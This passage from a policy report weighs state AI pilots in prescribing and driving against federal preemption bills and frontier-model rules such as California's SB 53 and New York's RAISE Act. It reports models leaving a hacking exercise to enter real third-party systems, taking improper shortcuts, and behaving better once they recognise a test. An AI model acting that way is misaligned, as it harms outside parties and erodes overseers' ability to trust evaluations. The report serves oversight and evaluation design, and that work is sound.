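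ADVOCATE's plan for choosing sites is better than Utah's. ARPA-H intends to deploy the AI in places ranging from major health systems to rural clinics, so the results should cover a wider range of patients and levels of professional backup. But ARPA-H has a conflict of interest like that of Utah's AI office, because it is paying for products it hopes will be the first to win authorization. The FDA decides whether to authorize them, but it belongs to the same department as ARPA-H.

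### Federal measures in late 2026

Federal law could provide a way for state evidence to inform national rules, or it could stop states from collecting that evidence. By late November, the main federal attempts to override state AI laws were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of them a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026). The table shows where the main measures stood in early December. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January must be reintroduced.

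| Measure | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy Technology Act | Let an AI qualify as a prescriber | Introduced January 2025, not enacted |
| SANDBOX Act | Waive federal rules for AI tests | Introduced September 2025, not enacted |
| Executive Order 14365 | Challenge state AI laws in court and withhold some federal money | Signed December 2025 |
| Federal Trade Commission statement | Declare that federal law overrides some state AI laws | Proposed July 2026 |
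| FRONTIER Act | Limit new state duties on AI developers | In the House, under revision |
| SELF DRIVE Act | Set federal rules for driverless cars | Passed a House subcommittee 12–11, February 2026 |
| BUILD America 250 Act | Set federal rules for driverless trucks, among much else | Passed a House committee 62–2, May 2026 |

The Healthy Technology Act would let an AI prescribe only if the FDA had authorized it and the state allowed it. That would suit a system in which states run trials and the FDA reviews the results. Some states may be ready to take part, since PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back* describes bills in Idaho and Iowa that would license autonomous AI providers.

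Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would let companies obtain temporary waivers of federal regulations for up to ten years, according to Hooper, Lundy & Bookman (2026). Utah can waive only its own rules, so a company could combine state and federal waivers to test an AI prescriber with clear permission from both governments. But ten years is a long time to rely on waivers, and Utah's three-year limit puts more pressure on officials to decide what they have learned.

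President Trump's executive order told the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast. A state with "onerous" AI laws can also lose some federal broadband money. The order doesn't repeal any state law, and Utah's pilots are an unlikely target because they relax a restriction rather than add one. Still, fear of a lawsuit or lost funds might discourage a state from requiring detailed safety reports.

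That pressure may already be affecting state laws. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a milder one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on suits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The Federal Trade Commission's proposed statement would treat laws like Colorado's original law as overridden where they conflict with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to do this.

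Congress can override state laws by statute, which is called preemption. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Their later FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, but would preserve both generally applicable laws and rules for those who deploy or use AI.

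Medical licensing should therefore survive, but pilots get much of their evidence through rules on the three barred subjects. Doctronic both develops its AI and uses it to treat patients. If courts read "developer" broadly, a company like it might dispute a state's reporting rules. Utah would have a good reply, because Doctronic accepted its reporting duties by contract in return for regulatory relief. A state that imposed the same duties on every company by law would be more open to challenge. In November, Trahan proposed a revision that would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one, which would largely solve the problem.

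The White House had asked Congress to legislate by the end of the year, according to Proskauer. Democrats will control both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue, though a federal standard is possible.

The SELF DRIVE Act would be the first federal statute devoted to the safety of autonomous vehicles, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). It would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that under the January draft, states could not regulate a vehicle's automated driving once the federal safety agency had that safety case on file, although state rules for vehicles already in use might survive.

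According to PolicySoup's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), the bill would also create a national repository of crashes and mileage. This would provide the mileage needed to calculate crash rates, which the federal crash reports lack. But if the bill also ended California's staged permits, researchers would have better data but fewer differences between states to study. Trahan wanted the bill to require more data on cars that stop unexpectedly and obstruct emergency crews. Those objections deserve attention because states that lose the power to demand a type of data can't collect it themselves when the federal form omits it.

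The truck provisions have more support. They would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a standard requiring each manufacturer to show that its trucks perform at least as safely as human-driven ones. The full House has not voted on them, despite the title of *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026). They are part of a $580 billion transportation bill, and Congress has extended the current transportation law only until December 11, according to APTA's *Congress Passes CR and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension* (2026). Wilson (2026) reports in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* that the likely next chair of the House transportation committee has said negotiators won't start from scratch. The truck provisions could therefore return in 2027.

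In September, without waiting for Congress, the US Department of Transportation published a strategy that includes the first federal safety standards for how well automated vehicles drive. California's experience with construction zones would be an obvious source of test scenarios.

### Several state trials or one national trial

One reason to base national rules on several states' trials is that a smaller trial exposes fewer patients to a fault in the AI. Suppose a fault seriously harms 1 patient in 500, and it takes two months to find it in hospital records. A state with 1,000 new patients a month would have about 4 serious harms in that time, while a national trial with 20,000 a month would have about 80. Separate trials also give several regulators a chance to notice a problem, and they test more than one set of rules. If the AI does well in four states with different companies, patients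 and supervision, Congress has better reason to expect the same in a fifth.

A national trial would detect changes in rare harm much faster than a state trial. Detecting a fall in serious harm from 1% to 0.8% requires 35,000 AI patients. One state would need nearly three years to enroll them, but a national trial enrolling 20,000 a month could do it in less than two months, plus time for follow-up. A federal sponsor could also pay reluctant clinics to take part, which would reduce the selection effects in volunteer states.

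Congress may not be able to combine the results of separate state pilots if each uses different standards and definitions. For example, Legion Health must reach 98% agreement with its reviewers, while Doctronic has no pass mark. A "serious event" in one agreement may also be a "complaint" in another.

The national trial is better for measuring rare harm, as long as earlier pilots have already exposed the common faults. But because it uses a single protocol, one mistake can affect every site. For example, if the protocol never gives the AI access to health records, even a million cases won't show whether the records would have helped.

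### A shared protocol across states

States could get much of the benefit of a national trial by agreeing on a protocol to share definitions, pool their data and deliberately vary a few features. Each state would keep control of its own pilot and could stop it at any time.

The definitions would cover wrong renewals, levels of harm, complex cases and the period in which a company must look for hospital admissions. Every record would include the AI's version, the drug, the type of review and the number of patients who dropped out. A university could hold the data, and one panel of clinicians could grade cases from all the states without knowing where they came from.

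Pooling results from several states makes the reweighted prediction more precise. Suppose one state observes 10 serious harms in 1,000 complex cases. The 95% interval for the true rate is about 0.5% to 1.8%. Assuming the rate for simple cases is known, the national prediction of 0.46% then has a range of about 0.25% to 0.80%. If four states together observe 40 harms in 4,000 complex cases, that range narrows to about 0.35% to 0.60%.

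The states should compare their results before combining them. Three states with 5 harms each and a fourth with 25 would also add up to 40, but the average would hide a serious problem in the fourth. The evaluator should check whether the states differed in patients, software or backup before using any national figure.

Planned variation would show which safeguards matter. Utah has already faced two of these choices, whether to require a health record and whether a physician must check each renewal before it goes out. Four states could test both at once by assigning patients at random to one of four combinations:

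| | Physician checks before issue | Physician checks afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Health record required** | 1,000 patients per state | 1,000 patients per state |
| **Health record optional** | 1,000 patients per state | 1,000 patients per state |

Both comparisons use all 16,000 patients. One compares 8,000 patients with a required record to 8,000 without one, and the other compares two groups of 8,000 that differ in the timing of the physician's check. If 2% of renewals are wrong in one group, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to about 1.4% in the other. A study in one state alone, with 2,000 patients in each group, could reliably detect only a fall to about 0.9%. Grading all 16,000 cases would take about 1,300 hours at five minutes each.

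Every state should test all four combinations. If Utah required records and Texas didn't, a difference in their results could come from the records or from any other difference between the two states. The version without a prior check should be limited to drugs that have passed a first phase of physician review.

A shared protocol has drawbacks. States would have to negotiate it, a company that disliked the terms could go to a state outside the group, and the member states would all still be volunteers. Federal money could help with the first two problems by paying for the data center and for evaluation in states that join. The FDA could help most by saying in advance which results it would accept as evidence.

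Driverless cars are an easier place to start because California has already defined some of the measures. Virginia has no specific law on testing or deploying them, and in August a legislative work group there recommended a phased pilot run by the state's motor vehicle department, according to All Virginia News' *Arlington wants a say as Virginia lawmakers weigh rules for self-driving cars* (2026). Virginia could adopt California's definitions of hard braking, system failures and immobilized cars, and also record the software version and type of road. The two states could then compare the same company's cars from the first month of the pilot.

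## Using state results for frontier AI models

If a state's prescription renewal pilot runs on a general-purpose model and rarely harms anyone, that is nearly always weak evidence that the model itself is fairly safe. A successful pilot may also suggest that limited, supervised trials would work for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. That inference is reasonable for everyday harms but not for catastrophic ones.

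### From the product to the model

The safety record of Doctronic's renewal service reflects its drug list, escalation rules and physician review as well as its model. If 10,000 renewals caused no serious harm, then by the rule of three the true rate of serious harm would probably be below 0.03% of renewals. That limit would not apply to how often the same model writes insecure software, because none of the 10,000 cases involved software.

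The model's tools matter as much as its task. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 35%), affecting real people and organizations. The same model could have a spotless record in a service that only let it question patients, check pharmacy records, and renew prescriptions or escalate.

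An update can also make a model's earlier record a poor guide to its behavior. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested two successive versions of another Anthropic model on a task that tempts models to take an improper shortcut. Fable 5.1 took the shortcut in 57% of runs, and Fable 5.2 in 34%. When the instructions began with a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rates were 53% and 7%. The result is tentative and comes from a single task, but nobody could have predicted Fable 5.2's response to that sentence from Fable 5.1's.

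Bad results are more likely than good ones to apply to other products that use the same model. If a model fails to follow clear escalation rules in a narrow job under close supervision, regulators have reason to look for the same fault in those products. Utah could make this easier by requiring each company to identify its underlying model and by sharing reports of serious faults with other states.

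### Where the pilot method stops working

Five features made the prescribing and driving programs informative, or could have done so. The table shows how well each applies when the concern is catastrophic harm from a frontier model.

| Feature | In prescribing or driving | For catastrophic harm from a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded scope | A list of drugs or roads | One model does thousands of different tasks |
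| Frequent, visible harm | Waymo had 183 injury crashes to analyze | There may be no earlier cases to count |
| Local effects | Utah's patients bear most of the risk | A model can damage computers in any country |
| Reversibility | California took Waymo off the freeways | Nobody can recall a model that thieves have copied |
| Human comparator | Police records show how often people crash | There is no ordinary human rate to compare with |

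Many everyday uses of a frontier model still have most of these features. A state could test a chatbot that advises people on unemployment benefits, count its wrong answers, and compare them with those of human caseworkers. This method fails when the harm is too rare to count.

Suppose a frontier model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year (an invented figure). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that, regulators would need about 3,000 model-years without a catastrophe. With ten models running at once, that would take 300 years. If the true rate were higher, regulators might learn this only after a catastrophe.

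Driverless-car researchers could use serious injuries as a guide to deaths, but it isn't clear that small AI incidents are a similar guide to large ones. For example, a model that deletes the wrong files and one that helps somebody make a biological weapon may have no fault in common.

Harm that crosses borders also undermines Brandeis's argument for state experiments, because he assumed that the rest of the country would be safe from them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models entered real third-party systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The owners of those systems had no part in the tests. A state can accept a risk for its own residents, but has no authority to accept one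 for a company in another state or country.

These incidents were also hard to find. Anthropic found three in its first search of about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, which dated from January, only after discovering in August that the search had missed some transcripts. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious. The search was thorough, but a Claude reviewer might overlook the same warning signs as the Claude model it is checking.

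### Models that recognize a test

A pilot is useful only if the AI behaves the same way during the pilot as it will afterwards. In China's policy trials, local governments behaved differently during the test. With a frontier model, the AI itself may behave differently while it is being tested.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. Chinese models also show this ability, known as evaluation awareness. The Singapore-based lab Neo Research gave Kimi K2.6 a score of 60% for it, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026). Chinese models had scored close to zero a few months earlier, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*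 (Chow, 2026).

To see how much this could distort a result, let a be the share of tests that a model recognizes, q its rate of bad behavior in those tests, and p its rate the rest of the time. The evaluator will observe:

a × q + (1 − a) × p

If the model misbehaves in 5% of real cases but never when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 96% of tests, the evaluator will see a rate of 0.2%. The true rate is 25 times as high. Running more tests would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong rate.

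This is close to a worst case, since a model can suspect a test without changing its behavior. Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) examines how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially. The correct purpose and an incorrect one shifted the results in opposite directions.

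That may explain why one sentence had such a large effect on Fable 5.2, since it stated the test's purpose as well as its existence. It also means regulators can't fix the problem by assuming every model is somewhat worse than its test score. They would have to compare tests with real use for each model, which OpenAI is now starting to do.

State pilots involve real patients and roads, which makes it harder for an AI to tell that it is being tested. But its instructions could still reveal that a physician will check its work. Utah could require Doctronic to give the AI identical instructions in every phase and to choose cases for review only after the AI has made its decision. Then, if quality dropped when supervision loosened, it would be less likely that the AI had noticed the change and behaved differently.

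### METR's review of Anthropic's safety argument

Regulators can't count catastrophes before they happen, so they have to judge arguments about why one is unlikely. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes such an argument about misalignment, meaning behavior that conflicts with what the developer intended. The argument rests on eight claims, one of which is that severe, widespread misalignment that the company has not detected is very unlikely. The report treats reversible and irreversible threats separately, and its listed limitations include the possibility that a model recognizes it is being tested without this being detected.

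METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed that section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

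If today's models are safe mainly because they aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, their good record offers less reassurance about each more capable model that follows.

In its other reviews, METR also accepted the conclusion but doubted the evidence. In May, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, but found that Anthropic's report did not establish this. The report relied partly on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepted that the catastrophic risk was low, but said Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

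### What could carry over

Permission for driverless cars comes in stages, starting with the safest, in which a trained driver sits behind the wheel. A frontier model's first stage is use inside the company that built it, which may be the most dangerous stage. Anthropic's report treats catastrophic harm from customers' use as unlikely compared with harm from internal use. A permit system that began at public release would therefore start too late. Internal use would also need approval, based on what the model can do and which tools it has rather than on a number of trouble-free cases.

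California already asks driverless-car companies to describe their safety cases. Safety cases are even more useful for frontier models, because an argument can address a harm that has never happened. But one hidden fault can undermine several parts of the argument. Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If they fail independently, 0.1% of dangerous actions get past all three. If a common fault defeats all three 5% of the time, at least 5% get past, which is at least 50 times as many. A regulator should ask whether each claim would still hold if the model had recognized that it was being tested.

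Incident reports should cover break-ins, attempts to evade monitoring and failed safeguards, whether or not anyone was hurt. Near misses matter more with frontier models than in prescribing, because the first injury could be part of a catastrophe.

METR tried outside auditing in early 2026 with a pilot risk assessment involving Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The nonprofit Transluce was due to start a six-week assessment inside OpenAI in early December. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and can request the removal of non-public information from the report. Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. It takes no payment, will disclose which requests OpenAI refused, and will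 give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

These arrangements are better than self-assessment, but the company still controls them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and too thinly staffed to check it, and has no authority that the company can't revoke. The objection about authority is the strongest. METR has repeatedly criticized Anthropic's evidence, which makes it unlikely that METR is captive to the company. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A state could give auditors a legal right to see the evidence and report it to a regulator, even if some of it stayed confidential.

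A regulator could narrow the use of a frontier model, roughly as California restricted Waymo, by ordering the developer to cut off the model's internet access or limit it to selected customers. AISI did something similar to its own work after the Mythos 5 incident. It paused its riskiest hacking tests until it had tightened internet controls, added live monitoring and reassessed how it designed the tests, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It resumed most testing about two months after reporting the incident. Such restrictions work only while someone controls the model, so they would do little about a model that anyone can download.

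### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are the main state laws on frontier models, and neither creates a pilot. They require developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risk and to report certain incidents. Developers don't need permission to release a model, and the states don't waive rules, set trial periods or choose comparison groups.

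Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists the duties the law imposes: publish a safety framework, publish a report before releasing a new model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. The law does not require a kill switch or a fixed set of tests, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

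New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The amendment adopted California's thresholds and some of its key definitions but kept a much shorter reporting deadline than California's, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
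| Frontier model | More than 10²⁶ computing operations in training | Same |
| Large developer | More than $500 million in annual revenue | Same |
| Incident deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining, or having good reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
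| First state report on incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |

Both laws define a critical safety incident narrowly. It includes:

- access to, changes to or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission, if this causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
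- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Someone could therefore steal a frontier model, and the theft would not be reportable until a person was hurt, when it would be too late to get the model back. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed would probably not be reportable either, unless they caused an injury or involved deceiving the company. Anthropic published them anyway and told the affected parties, but a more secretive company might not have. The states should require companies to report any theft of a model's weights and any unauthorized entry into outside systems.

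The difference between a 72-hour and a 15-day reporting deadline matters less than it appears, because Anthropic took about seven months to find the January break-in, and neither deadline would have started running until then. The laws would speed up reports more if they required companies to search their records regularly, as Anthropic eventually did.

New York's incident report includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use, according to IRMI. Members of the public can also file one. The reports would be much more useful for comparing cases if they also included the model version, its tools, the safeguards in place, and how the company learned of the incident.

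The laws also leave each company to write its own safety framework. New York can fine a large developer for breaking its framework, which gives the company a reason to promise less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic created a second, weaker compliance framework with no binding provisions on internal use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Lawmakers removed a requirement for outside auditors from New York's original bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. New York will still charge large developers to fund its oversight office.

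It is too early to judge the results. New York's law has not taken effect, and neither state's first report on incidents is due before 2027. Those reports will combine incidents and leave out company names, so they may show how often companies report incidents but not which safeguards failed. Congress could also override both laws before they produce much evidence.

### What would show that pilots help

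Optimists about pilots expect agencies to get better at auditing through practice. Brookings similarly describes SB 53 as a way to start with disclosure and build evidence for later regulation. There are already some signs of this learning. Utah set no pass marks for Doctronic but strict ones for Legion Health, and California replaced its misleading disengagement reports. Outside scrutiny has also exposed problems that a company missed. Anthropic discovered the gap in its search while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

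Agencies would also find common harms early. A state that reviews thousands of AI decisions in benefits offices and clinics will learn how models misreport their work and what companies tend to leave out of their reports. Those lessons should help with frontier models, even if the error rates don't apply.

Skeptics worry that success in mild cases will make officials more confident than the evidence justifies. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a model has a rare, catastrophic fault. A prescribing pilot has a 95% chance of a clean record if the fault is absent and 94% if it is present, because prescription renewals would hardly ever trigger it. By Bayes' rule, a clean record should lower the officials' estimate only from 10% to 9.9%. But after a successful pilot, good publicity and a year of working with the company, they may feel far more reassured than this small change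 justifies.

Experts disagree even about tests that look directly for dangerous behavior. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, found no consensus on whether scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave provide meaningful evidence. A state agency should therefore be very cautious about treating successful prescription renewals as evidence that a frontier model is safe.

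To test the optimists' claim, a laboratory could plant a hidden fault in a model and ask several audit teams to find it, some from agencies that had run pilots and some from agencies that had not. If the experienced teams found the fault more often, with the same time and access, they would have learned something from the pilots that was useful for frontier models. Evidence that agencies used near misses to get faults fixed before anyone was hurt would also support the optimists.

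Evidence for the skeptics would be easier to find in official decisions. A state would be making the mistake they fear if it scaled back its review of a frontier model because the model had done well in a clinic, without any new evidence about severe harms. A serious incident involving a model that had passed every mild test would be stronger evidence, especially if officials had cited those tests in deciding not to investigate further.
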